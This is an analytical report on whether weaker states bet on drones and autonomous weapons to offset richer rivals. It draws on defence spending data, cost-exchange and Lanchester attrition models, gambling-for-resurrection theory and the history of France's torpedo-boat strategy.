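# Do materially weaker states bet on autonomous weapons to offset stronger rivals?

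## What it means for a weaker state to bet on autonomy

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. Some drones need a pilot at a screen for the whole flight, while others carry software that navigates, follows a target or, in a few cases, finds one. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Iran and Turkey have also built large drone programmes. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Turkey all have far smaller military budgets than the United States. Their use of drones has given rise to the idea that a state that cannot match a stronger rival's aircraft, tanks and ships will invest in cheap uncrewed weapons, and the software that runs them, to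 cancel the rival's advantage. Strategists call this an offset, which means competing on different terms instead of matching the rival's forces.

The hypothesis is that states devote an unusually large share of their military effort to drones and AI-enabled weapons *because* a rival is richer than they are. Buying drones, making them autonomous and gaining from either are separate steps, and a state may take one without the next. It may buy a million drones that all need a pilot, or add autonomy to its weapons and still lose. Defeat would not refute the hypothesis, and victory would not confirm it, because it concerns why states invest in these weapons rather than whether they win. Evidence that poorer states put no larger a share of their effort into these weapons than their richer rivals do would count against it, as would evidence that the share rises with something other than the gap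 in resources.

### Weaker than whom

A state is materially weaker if it has a smaller economy or military budget than the specific rival it faces, so the same state can be weaker than one rival and stronger than another. Russia spent about $190 billion on its military in 2025, according to the yearly estimates of SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute. That was more than twice Ukraine's spending of about $84.1 billion, but less than an eighth of the $1,581 billion that NATO's 32 members spent between them. Turkey is in a similar position, since it spends over three times as much as Greece but less than a sixth as much as Russia.

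The hypothesis can fit almost any case if the researcher doesn't specify the rival. SIPRI reports that Russia turned to large numbers of cheaper weapons as its invasion became a war of attrition, and that drones partly made up for earlier losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. This fits the hypothesis if Russia's rival is NATO, which is richer, but not if it is Ukraine, which is poorer and is the country Russia fires these drones at. A fair test has to name the rival beforehand. In wartime, that is the state under attack, and in peacetime, it is the state that military planners prepare to fight.

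How much weaker a state looks also depends on the measure. NATO's total military spending includes American forces in the Pacific, while its European members alone spent $559 billion, about three times as much as Russia. Military spending was 40 per cent of GDP in Ukraine and 7.5 per cent in Russia, which implies that Russia's economy is about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, though its military budget is only a little over twice as large. SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor, so Ukraine has more to fight with than its own spending. Both countries' figures are estimates, and about 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget is classified.

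### Autonomy, function by function

Autonomy is a weapon's ability to carry out a function, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a person controlling it at that moment. A weapon can be autonomous in one function but not in another. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) advised diplomats to discuss autonomy in weapons rather than a general category of autonomous weapons. This approach also makes drones easier to compare.

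People do nearly all the work in a remote-controlled strike. The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone, which is small and cheap, sees through its camera and steers it into the target. CSIS counts three to six people behind one such strike, including an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. The link between pilot and drone is the weak point, because jamming (radio interference), hills or distance can cut it. More autonomy is one remedy, and another is to connect the drone to its pilot by a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) ranks fibre-optic drones among the most sought-after systems at the front.

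Iran's Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, meaning it flies to a target and destroys itself there. The basic version needs no pilot because it follows a pre-programmed route to coordinates entered before launch.

With terminal guidance, software steers the drone over the last stretch, usually to a target that a person has chosen. The Switchblade 600, from the American company AeroVironment, is an example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators of earlier versions did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive, though the guidance could keep pursuing the chosen target if the link to the operator failed.

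Weapons that select their own targets predate the current interest in AI. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, describes Israel's Harpy, which has had this ability since the early 1990s. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. The Harpy circles, searches for radar emissions and compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives on a match but breaks off if the radar goes silent.

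The Shahed and the Harpy both fly with nobody at the controls, but they are autonomous in different senses. The Shahed steers to stored coordinates and has no description of its target, so if the trucks there drove off an hour ago, it hits an empty field. The Harpy compares the objects it detects with a description, so what it strikes depends on which radar is switched on. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) explains why this difference matters legally. A person who preselects a target can verify it before launch, whereas a person who gives the weapon a category can settle beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets but must leave the weapon to establish that a particular object is one.

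Official definitions draw the line in roughly the same place, although governments have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Under the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention, whereas a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. A Shahed sent to fixed coordinates is therefore semi-autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also excludes it from autonomous weapons, because autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a pre-defined target, is not enough by itself. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a United Nations group of governmental experts, uses the words "identify, select, and engage" and includes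 systems whose target parameters were set by a human, so the Harpy's human-made library would not exempt it.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous does not depend on its technical sophistication. The ICRC treats a landmine as an autonomous weapon because a sensor, not a person, triggers it, although the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. A drone that finds its own way across hundreds of kilometres to a power station is not an autonomous weapon. A state that builds thousands of Shaheds has therefore bet on range and large numbers of cheap drones, but not necessarily on software that picks targets.

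### Three ways to measure a disproportionate bet

A weaker state's bet on autonomy can be "disproportionate" only in comparison with another state, most naturally its rival, or else a state of similar means that faces no stronger rival. Three shares are worth comparing: drones as a share of military spending, drones as a share of weapons bought, and drones with autonomous functions as a share of all drones.

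Ukraine shows how much the two spending measures can differ. Its procurement agency contracted for about $8 billion of aerial drones in the first half of 2026, twice as much as in the same months of 2025. If the second half matches the first, the year's total will be about $16 billion. For the denominators, *Ukraine* (2025), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives the defence and security budget that President Zelensky signed in December 2025. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026* reports the sum that a deputy defence minister said the country needed, half of it from partners. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine allocates record 955 billion hryvnias for weapons in 2026 budget* (2025) gives the weapons line of the draft budget.

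| Denominator | Size | Share for $16 billion of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Total need for 2026, partners included (Militarnyi) | $120 billion | 13% |
| Estimated military spending in 2025 (SIPRI) | $84.1 billion | 19% |
| Defence and security budget for 2026 (OSW) | $66.3 billion | 24% |
| Weapons in the draft budget for 2026 (Euromaidan Press) | $23 billion | 70% |

The upper three rows all measure the share of military spending, but they differ by a factor of nearly two. The bottom row is the share of weapons bought, which is far higher because its denominator excludes soldiers' pay and other running costs. That share is also uncertain, because a revised budget has 1.37 trillion hryvnias for developing and buying weapons, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv prepares massive defence spending increase in 2026 budget*. If this replaces the draft's 955 billion, the drone share falls to about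 half. If it is added to that sum, as the small amount for soldiers' pay listed beside it suggests, the share falls below a third.

Officials' statements are consistent with unmanned systems making up a high share of the weapons Ukraine buys. The Ministry of Defence's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* reports that purchases of unmanned systems first exceeded purchases of ammunition the previous year. In Odessa Journal's *The Ministry of Defense allocates the largest share of its funds*, Ivan Havryliuk, then first deputy minister, said that most of the ministry's money for weapons and equipment went to unmanned systems. But aid distorts this measure. When allies donate tanks and air-defence missiles, Ukraine's own purchases tilt towards drones even if the army's whole stock of weapons does not. Allies also pay for drones directly, spending about €1.6 billion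 between January and April 2026, according to Kiel Institute figures in Ukrinform's *Europe allocates nearly EUR 1.6B for drones for Ukraine*. Drones' share of military spending is a better measure of effort because it at least takes the cost of soldiers into account. Their share of weapons bought is best used only for states that pay for their own arsenals.

Absolute sums would be a misleading measure of how heavily a state bets on autonomy. The Pentagon has asked for $53.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had about $226 million the year before. The request is over three times Ukraine's annual pace of spending, but under 6 per cent of what the United States spent on its military in 2025. *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* lists operator training, logistics and defences against enemy drones within the request,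 so the share for drones alone would be smaller.

The third measure, the share of drones with autonomous functions, is the only one that bears directly on autonomy, and it is the hardest to obtain. Budgets don't show which drones have autonomous software, and observers disagree about what particular weapons can do. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to find and strike targets with no operator, while CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded this kind of full autonomy and in another that Russia is already fielding it. Some drones can also do more than they are allowed to do. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but in practice an operator makes the final decision on each strike. A usable count would have to separate what the drones can do from what commanders let them do, and navigation aids from target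 selection.

### What else could explain the same purchases

Poor states with rich rivals tend to have other problems, and several of these could lead them to acquire many drones even if the gap in resources played no part.

War is the most obvious alternative explanation. An army in combat uses up weapons quickly, learns which ones work and buys more of them. Since March 2026 Ukraine has ranked drones by combat data and bought from the ranking, which no army at peace can do. If war is the cause, both the richer and the poorer belligerent should turn to drones, and their drone use should rise when the fighting starts, not when the gap between them opens. Weak states at peace should hold back. Taiwan is a useful test because China spends about eighteen times as much on its military as Taiwan does, a far wider gap than the one between Russia and Ukraine. If weakness alone explains the bet,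 Taiwan should be betting more heavily than Ukraine.

An army that turns to autonomy because it is short of soldiers should spend differently from one that does so because it is weaker than its rival. Remote-controlled drones need crews, so an army short of soldiers should spend above all on functions that let fewer operators do more, whether its rival is rich or poor. Wealthy states have the same motive because they value their crews highly. CSIS notes that when a two-person American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. A shortage of soldiers is hard to separate from weakness, since the smaller side in a long war often runs out of soldiers first. In that case, weakness may lead a state to autonomy by causing the shortage.

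If weaker states build drones because they can't get foreign weapons, they should build more when suppliers cut them off and lose interest when supply resumes, even if the gap in budgets stays the same. Army Technology reports that imports fell from 54 per cent of Ukraine's equipment purchases in 2024 to 18 per cent in 2025, and names slower American supply as a likely reason. A state in this position should also make more of everything it can manufacture, including shells. If its drone production grows much faster than its other arms production, lack of access cannot fully explain the growth.

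A government that buys drones for prestige would favour large, visible aircraft for parades and export fairs, in small numbers and perhaps with little training behind them. It might buy them even without a stronger rival. The weakness explanation implies cheap weapons bought in bulk and aimed at one opponent's particular strengths. Imitating a leading power is a motive closely related to prestige. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that American plans for autonomy had prompted reactions from Russia and China, whereas the weakness explanation would require the weaker states to move first.

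The explanation from wealth and skills contradicts the hypothesis. Adoption capacity is the money, skills and organisation a military needs to use a new technology well. If it is decisive, rich states should adopt autonomous weapons first and most, especially where the software is difficult. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen judged that the United States had the most visible military research on autonomy, and they listed cost and institutional resistance among the obstacles everywhere. The United States has the world's largest military budget, and its effort has since grown. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes preparations for a command devoted to autonomous weapons.

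Weakness and capacity might also jointly determine how heavily a state bets on autonomy. A state would want an offset more as the gap with its rival grew, but a poorer state would be less able to build one. The heaviest bets would then come from states in the middle, which are poorer than their rival but have their own engineers and factories. A study that tested only for a linear relation between weakness and drones could miss this pattern.

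## Formal arguments about what the weaker side should choose

An offset makes sense for a weaker state only if it offers a better chance than buying the same weapons as its rival in smaller numbers. Models of cost, attrition and risk give reasons it might, but their assumptions often fail in real wars. Research on how militaries adopt new technology mostly suggests it would not.

### Making the rival spend more

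The simplest argument concerns money. The cost-exchange ratio, r, is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent on it. Suppose that the weaker state attacks with a budget of b, and that its rival has a larger budget, B. By the time the attacker has spent everything, the defender has had to spend r × b. The defender runs out of money first only if r × b is greater than B, that is, if

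r > B ÷ b

The weaker side can outlast a richer rival only if r, the rival's cost to stop a weapon divided by the weapon's cost, exceeds the ratio of the rival's budget to its own. NATO spends about eight times as much on its military as Russia does, so if every dollar of Russian drones cost NATO five dollars to stop, Russia would still run out of money first.

Missiles seldom produce a ratio that high. According to CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, American budget documents for 2024 suggest that defensive missiles cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones, because an interceptor needs exceptional speed, range and guidance to hit another missile. If r is two, an attacker paying American prices could exhaust a rival only if the rival's budget were less than twice its own.

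Cheap drones change the arithmetic. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* uses a price of $35,000 for a Russian-made Shahed, the midpoint between the lowest estimate and the more familiar figure of $50,000. A PAC-3 MSE, the interceptor that the American Patriot system fires, costs about $4 million according to Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*. One interceptor per drone gives

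r = $4,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 114

This is far above the eight that Russia would need against NATO, or the eighteen that Taiwan would need against China. The drone's price is uncertain, and Phenomenal World (2026) criticises the usual estimates as unscientific. But r is still 50 if the drone costs $80,000, as a British analyst estimated after inspecting parts of a captured Shahed. American forces faced a similar imbalance in 2026, when they sometimes fired missiles worth more than $1 million at Iranian drones (Fortune, 2026).

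A defender would run out of interceptors long before it ran out of money. If the defender fired one $4 million interceptor at each drone, an attacker would need about 395,000 drones to use up NATO's entire military spending for 2025. But CSIS puts production of PAC-3 interceptors at 48 a month, or 576 a year, even after output more than doubled. An attacker could use up a year's production with 576 drones, at a cost of about $20 million. Russia launched more than 7,000 one-way attack drones in the last four months of 2024, and at that rate a year's production would last less than ten days.

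A stock of interceptors shrinks each month by the number fired minus the number produced. A defender that starts with 1,000, receives 48 a month and fires 300 a month will run out in about four months. A bigger budget helps only if the defender can open new production lines or buy from another producer before then. The limit is tighter at sea, because a warship can fire only the missiles loaded in port.

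An attacker can succeed without bankrupting the defender, because interceptors fired at drones are no longer available for ballistic missiles, which cheaper defenses can't stop. When Iran launched 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, Israel let some of the less destructive ones through to save interceptors, according to the Modern War Institute. A weaker state with a few good missiles and many cheap drones could use the drones first to empty its rival's launchers.

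All of this assumes that the defender keeps firing expensive missiles, and Ukraine mostly doesn't. It uses heavy machine guns and false satellite-navigation signals against Shaheds, and more recently small interceptor drones. Suppose that such an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits 60 per cent of the time. If its crew can launch one, see whether it hit and launch another, it needs on average 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, interceptors per drone:

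r = ($3,000 ÷ 0.6) ÷ $35,000 = $5,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 0.14

The attacker now spends seven dollars for each dollar of defence, so it could exhaust only a defender with less than a seventh of its budget. A poorer attacker therefore can't win this way. Shooting down a drone would cost less than the drone itself even if the defence succeeded only 9 per cent of the time.

Often the crew has no time to see whether the first shot hit, so it must launch several interceptors together. Two let 16 per cent of drones through, three about 6 per cent and five about 1 per cent. Five cost $15,000, which puts r at 0.43. Ukraine's budget is 0.44 times Russia's, so Ukraine could send five at every drone and barely outlast Russia if both governments spent their entire budgets on the exchange.

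Interceptors also work better when crews coordinate. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (2026) compares spreading a single salvo of interceptors evenly across incoming drones with assigning them at random. With 20 interceptors, 10 drones and a hit rate of 60 per cent, an even spread lets 1.6 drones through on average. Random assignment lets through 2.9, because it sends four interceptors at some drones and none at others.

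The assumed price of $3,000 and success rate of 60 per cent are cautious. In WHMI's *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses, Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*, the Ukrainian producer Wild Hornets gives a price from $1,400 and a success rate of 90 per cent, up from about 70 per cent the previous autumn. It credits the improvement to experienced pilots and radar crews and better ground control systems. The interceptor's price excludes the cost of these, so the true ratio is somewhat higher.

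Many defence analysts argue that a defender should compare the cost of an interceptor with the damage it prevents, not with the cost of the drone it destroys. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre JAPCC, finds that the US Navy's missiles cost between 2 and 100 times as much as the Houthi weapons they stopped in the Red Sea, but counts the protection of the sea route as part of the return. CSIS gives the example of the USS *Gravely*, a $2 billion ship that shot down a cruise missile with cheap gunfire but had to let it come within a mile.

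This objection is right about whether to fire. If a $4 million missile has a good chance of saving a $2 billion ship, firing it is worth the cost, whatever the attacker paid. But that doesn't help a defender that has run out of missiles, which can happen just as fast when every shot is worth the cost.

The weaker state also has to know the cost-exchange ratio before it can plan around it. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, makes this point about a similar test that Americans once applied to missile defence. The test assumes that the adversary is confident of the true costs on both sides. CSIS couldn't calculate the ratio from Ukrainian air force data, which didn't show how Ukraine had stopped each drone. It instead calculated Russia's cost per target struck, which was about $350,000 for Shaheds, since roughly nine in ten failed to arrive, and about $1 million for the most cost-effective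 missile.

The cost-exchange argument supports cheap weapons, and autonomy matters only where it makes them cheaper or harder to stop. The argument can also favour the richer side, since Russia benefits even more than Ukraine from using cheap drones against costly interceptors.

### Numbers against quality

A state that buys cheap weapons can field more of them, but each is usually less capable. The usual way to weigh numbers against quality is a pair of attrition laws that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out during the First World War. Suppose the stronger side has S units, each destroying s enemy units a day, and the weaker side has W units, each destroying w. The rates s and w represent quality.

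The square law describes a battle in which every unit can see and aim at every enemy unit. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

dS/dt = −wW

dW/dt = −sS

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dS/dW = wW ÷ sS, which rearranges to sS dS = wW dW. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

sS² − wW² = constant

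The sides are evenly matched when the constant is zero, so that wW² = sS². If the weaker side has half as many units, W² is a quarter of S², so its unit quality, w, must be four times s. Numbers are squared because the larger force has twice as many shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. At exactly four times the quality, both forces dwindle to nothing together. The smaller side needs more than that to win, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out.

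The linear law describes a battle in which losses depend on the numbers of both sides, as when gunners shell an area without seeing individual targets and hit more if more enemies are in it:

dS/dt = −wWS

dW/dt = −sSW

Dividing now gives dS/dW = w ÷ s, so the constant quantity is sS − wW. The sides are evenly matched when wW = sS, so a force half the size needs units only twice as good. One-on-one duels give the same result, because the larger force can't use all its units at once.

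*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct fire and the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire. Drones don't fit neatly into either category. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law's main condition is that the two forces are exposed to each other and can target each other directly. An FPV drone pilot aims at a particular vehicle but sits out of sight, so the enemy often has to shell the area where it thinks the pilot is.

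*Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), an application to the Battle of Kursk in 1943, includes a mixed case that comes closer, with aimed fire from one side and area fire from the other. If the weaker side is the hidden one, its losses follow the linear law and its rival's follow the square law:

dS/dt = −wW

dW/dt = −sSW

The quantity that stays constant is now ½sS² − wW. At the start of the battle, each of the stronger side's units destroys sW enemy units a day. If the hidden force is half the size of its opponent, its units need only twice that opening rate to fight on even terms, compared with four times under the square law. But this advantage comes from staying hidden, and a richer army can hide its drone pilots too.

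Long-range drones such as the Shahed fit the laws even less well, because each can attack only once and targets such as power stations don't shoot back. The number of targets hit is roughly the number of drones multiplied by the chance that each arrives, until the attacker runs short of targets. Battles between drones may have thresholds that neither law contains. In the simulations in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), when the defending swarm's weapons fell below a certain range, the attacking swarm was effectively 10 to 100 times larger, and the number of defenders needed rose correspondingly. A state choosing between a cheap short-range drone and a more expensive long-range one therefore couldn't decide on unit price alone.

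Where the square law holds, it gives a strong argument for cheap weapons. If a weapon costs a tenth as much as a tank, a fixed budget buys ten times as many of them, and each tank would have to be a hundred times as effective as each cheaper weapon for the two forces to be equal. Under the linear law, it would have to be only ten times as effective.

But this reasoning applies to the richer side too, and it makes a smaller budget a greater handicap. If Russia and Ukraine both spent their whole military budgets on identical weapons, Russia would be about 2.3 times as strong under the linear law and about 5 times as strong under the square law. Buying many cheap weapons helps the weaker side only while its rival keeps buying expensive ones. Otherwise the weaker side should try to avoid square-law battles by hiding, dispersing, or fighting where the rival can't concentrate its forces.

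The laws also suggest why a weaker state might want autonomy and not just drones. If each crew flies one FPV drone at a time, an army with 1,000 crews and a million drones can fly only 1,000 at once. Software that let each crew fly four would quadruple the number in action and, under the square law, multiply the army's strength by sixteen. But here too, the rival can buy the same software.

### Why a trailing side might gamble

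The cost and attrition arguments assume that it is known how well weapons perform, but this is uncertain for a new weapon, and a side that is losing may welcome the uncertainty.

Suppose the stronger side always wins a war, and the rival has a strength of 60. With ordinary weapons, the weaker state reaches a strength of 45 and loses. An untried weapon gives it a 25 per cent chance of reaching 80 and a 75 per cent chance of falling to 20. This lowers its average strength from 45 to 35 but raises its chance of winning from zero to 25 per cent. The rival, which is already certain to win, has no reason to take a similar gamble.

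The gamble in this example makes sense when the weaker state is close enough to its rival that the lucky outcome would bring victory, and when a narrow defeat is about as bad as a crushing one. If the rival had a strength of 90, even the lucky outcome would lose, and the weaker state would do better to settle or save its money. If peace terms depended on how much strength each side had left, the harm of falling from 45 to 20 could outweigh a 25 per cent chance of victory.

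Economists have studied the same choice in races between firms. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, modelled an endless race in which each competitor picks a technology with either steady or erratic progress. He found conditions under which the leader chooses the steady one and the laggard the erratic one. In Anderson and Cabral (2004), *Go For Broke or Play it Safe*, competitors can change how widely results vary but not their average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and avoid them when far enough ahead. Payoffs in that model have an upper and a lower limit, so a player near the lower limit has little to lose.

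Liu (2023), *Hail Mary Pass*, models a race in which both players pay a running cost to stay in, either can drop out, and only the current leader can win at any moment. The safe option brings steady progress, while the risky one brings progress that varies randomly around a higher or lower average. In the model, the follower always takes the risky option for as long as it stays in, however poor the average, and drops out once the gap is too wide. The larger the prize relative to the running cost, the further behind the follower is willing to fall before dropping out.

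The leader's choice depends on how good the risky option is. If its average payoff is no better than the safe option's, the leader never takes it. If it is somewhat better, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to giving up, to finish the race. If it is much better, both players always take it. The weaker side's bet on autonomous weapons will therefore stand out only if the weapons are a doubtful investment. If they are clearly better than what they replace, rich and poor states alike should buy them, and heavy American spending would be no surprise.

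Liu's result also complicates any test that compares states by how far they trail their rivals. Taiwan might put less into an offset than Ukraine does because it is too far behind China, and this would still fit a model in which weakness encourages gambling. A researcher would need to specify in advance how large a gap makes a state drop out, or the model could explain almost any result.

A weaker state can also take risks while spending less in total than its rival. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* found that the leader in a two-stage patent race invests more than the follower, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. This fits the hypothesis that weaker states devote a larger share of their military effort to autonomous weapons better than the hypothesis that they spend more on them in total.

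Buying cheap drones in bulk, though, is not much of a gamble. If 14,700 drones each have an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching a target, about 1,470 will arrive, and the total will rarely be more than about 70 higher or lower. The results vary widely only when the drones succeed or fail together, for example because a new jammer blocks all of them or the same software error sends them all astray. The gambling models therefore apply better to relying on new software that might fail in every drone at once than to buying a million familiar drones.

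Governments may also gamble because their leaders have their own positions to protect. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) start from the fact that citizens know less about a war than their leader does, so they judge the leader by the result. A leader who ends a failing war will lose office, and so may continue a war that well-informed citizens would stop. Downs and Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection", and it serves the leader even when it is bad for the country.

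Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, reach a similar result without assuming that citizens know less. In their model, a leader needs the support of a majority of some group to stay in power, and each member is more likely to support the leader the better the war turns out. Suppose the group has 201 members and each supports the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of what is at stake. At a share of 45 per cent, the leader has about an 8 per cent chance of keeping a majority. A gamble with equal odds of a 35 or 55 per cent share has the same average but raises that chance to about 46 per cent. For a leader with a share of 55 per cent, a similar gamble would cut the chance from about 92 to 54 per cent.

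Goemans and Fey count a new weapon or strategy among the ways a leader can take such a risk. Their historical case is Germany's decision in early 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, though its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. In their model, however, a leader gambles when the war is going badly by the standards of the people who keep that leader in power, so the leader of a rich state losing a minor war could have the same motive. Evidence that failing governments buy untried weapons would support this theory, but it would support the hypothesis about weaker states only if governments also bought more of these weapons the further their resources fell short of their rivals'.

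A risky weapon may also endanger both sides. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with little capability doesn't use such a technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Whether the weaker side can use what it buys

A weaker state may have a sound reason to want an offset but be unable to build one. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies a theory of adoption capacity, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on the money and organisational change it requires. An innovation requires more money if each unit is expensive or if the technology has no civilian use. Stealth aircraft spread slowly for both reasons. Railways spread quickly across nineteenth-century Europe because merchants wanted them, and no country could keep a lasting lead.

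How much an innovation demands of a military's organisation depends on how far it disrupts what the military sees as its main task, or threatens the people with the highest status in it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because its navy was the world's best at using battleships, it at first wanted carriers mainly to spot targets for them. The United States and Japan, which had invested less in battleships, saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. Horowitz sees a similar risk for the US Air Force, which is dominated by fighter pilots and has hesitated over uncrewed aircraft.

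The theory's financial requirements favour rich states, but its organisational requirements can favour a newer or less established military. For AI, the balance depends partly on computing, because training an advanced algorithm can require expensive hardware, while running the finished software needs much less. Horowitz expects useful military software to spread fast and narrow the gaps between states if it resembles commercial software, but he expects rich states to pull further ahead if it depends on secret military research or vast computing power.

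Ukraine's experience since then fits the first possibility better, at least for small drones. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. But the technology is accessible to rich countries too, and Horowitz notes that those with small populations or high wages, such as Australia and Israel, have a strong incentive to replace soldiers with machines.

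Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, were more sceptical that weaker states could benefit. They argued that a drone is only one part of a costly and complex architecture, and that a military needs experience in coordinating many advanced platforms to use it well. They concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute power between states. In their longer article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), they challenged the common assumption in international relations scholarship that military hardware spreads easily.

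Later events have weakened part of this argument. Russia has made Shaheds with African labourers, Chinese components and an engine so simple that one captured example had no starter or flywheel. Such a weapon is much easier to make than the platforms the Gillis had in mind. But their point about the importance of the surrounding system still holds. CSIS attributes Ukraine's high interception rate partly to acoustic sensors, mobile gun teams and electronic warfare, which a shared digital map coordinates, and judges that the United States would struggle to field a comparable mix. The richest military therefore doesn't necessarily have the best system.

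Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* challenges the assumption that cheap autonomous weapons must favour the weaker side. It deals mainly with insurgents fighting a government, but its questions also apply to states. One is whether such weapons have diminishing returns, so that a rival spending ten times as much gets less than ten times the benefit.

Adding drones plausibly brings diminishing returns when targets are scarce. If each drone has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the target it attacks, a thousand drones spread evenly over 100 targets will destroy about 65 of them. Ten thousand will destroy practically all 100, about one and a half times as many for ten times the cost. The richer side is likely to meet this limit first, because its weaker opponent has fewer bases, ships and power stations to attack. In battles that follow the square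 law, by contrast, returns increase, and ten times as many drones have a hundred times the fighting strength. Whether a weaker state should make the bet depends heavily on which of these cases the war more closely resembles.

Autonomy may also help the stronger side through surveillance, which tolerates errors better than shooting does and so could become reliable sooner. According to the essay, governments are likely to gain more from it than insurgents, who survive by hiding. This advantage is less clear between two states, since both have troops and factories to conceal. But a weaker combatant may field autonomous weapons earlier, because it may accept error rates that a liberal democracy would not.

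Access to parts limits insurgents more than states, but it limits states too. CSIS cites a study linking over 80 per cent of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Shaheds to Western suppliers, often through intermediary firms that evade sanctions. A state that relies on a rival's electronics to offset that rival's strength can do so only until the rival cuts off the supply, which Western governments have so far found difficult.

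The rival can also copy the weapon. Russia was launching Shaheds at Ukraine by the autumn of 2022, and by 2026 American forces were using their own low-cost attack drone in Iran, as Ohio State University's *Cheap Weapons, Expensive Consequences* reports. If both sides have the same cheap drones and the same cheap interceptors, they face the same cost-exchange ratio, and the larger budget decides the outcome. Copying can also produce the countermeasure. In the late nineteenth century, navies countered small, fast torpedo boats partly by building destroyers, which were also small and fast.

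An offset gives the weaker side time more than a permanent advantage, and how much time depends on how fast the rival's bureaucracy moves. To keep the advantage, the weaker state has to replace its designs faster than the rival copies them. That takes engineers, factories and an army willing to change its habits, and Horowitz and the Gillis doubt that every weaker state has these.

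## Earlier attempts to offset a stronger rival with new weapons

France, the United States and Egypt have each tried to cancel a rival's advantage with a new kind of weapon, and their experience gives a rough idea of how long an offset lasts. France had less to spend on ships than Britain, Egypt had a worse air force than Israel, and the United States, though richer than the Soviet Union, had fewer troops in Europe.

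### France's torpedo boats

France had the world's second-largest navy for much of the nineteenth century but could not afford to catch up with Britain's. In the 1840s it tried to offset Britain's lead with steam warships, which officers known as the Materialists hoped would make the British sailing fleet obsolete. King Louis Philippe sharply increased the naval budget in 1846–47, but Britain built steam warships quickly enough to stay ahead, as Canuel recounts in *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole* (2018).

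In 1869 a French naval captain, Richild Grivel, argued that France should fight fleet battles against weaker navies. Against Britain, it should ignore the Royal Navy's 20,000 guns and attack the country's 50,000 merchant ships until insurance became too expensive for anyone to send goods in them. Grivel's plan closely matches the hypothesis about weaker states, because his choice of weapons depended on whether the enemy was stronger.

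Théophile Aube, a captain who later became an admiral, went further. He expected all navies to reach the same technical standard eventually, so that numbers alone would decide a fleet battle and the weaker side would refuse to fight one. He therefore wanted to raid commerce in any war, even against a weaker navy, and thought the torpedo boat would replace the battleship as the most important warship. His followers, many of them young officers, became known as the Jeune École, or "Young School".

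Robert Whitehead, a British engineer on the Adriatic coast, developed the self-propelled torpedo. His 1866 prototype ran at about 6 knots for 200 yards. The torpedo carried an explosive charge to a ship's hull, so a small boat could sink a battleship costing many times as much. The British naval theorist Julian Corbett, quoted in War on the Rocks, called this "battle power" of small craft entirely new in naval warfare. Early successes encouraged the Jeune École. At Fuzhou in 1884, for example, two French torpedo boats sank the flagship of a Chinese fleet.

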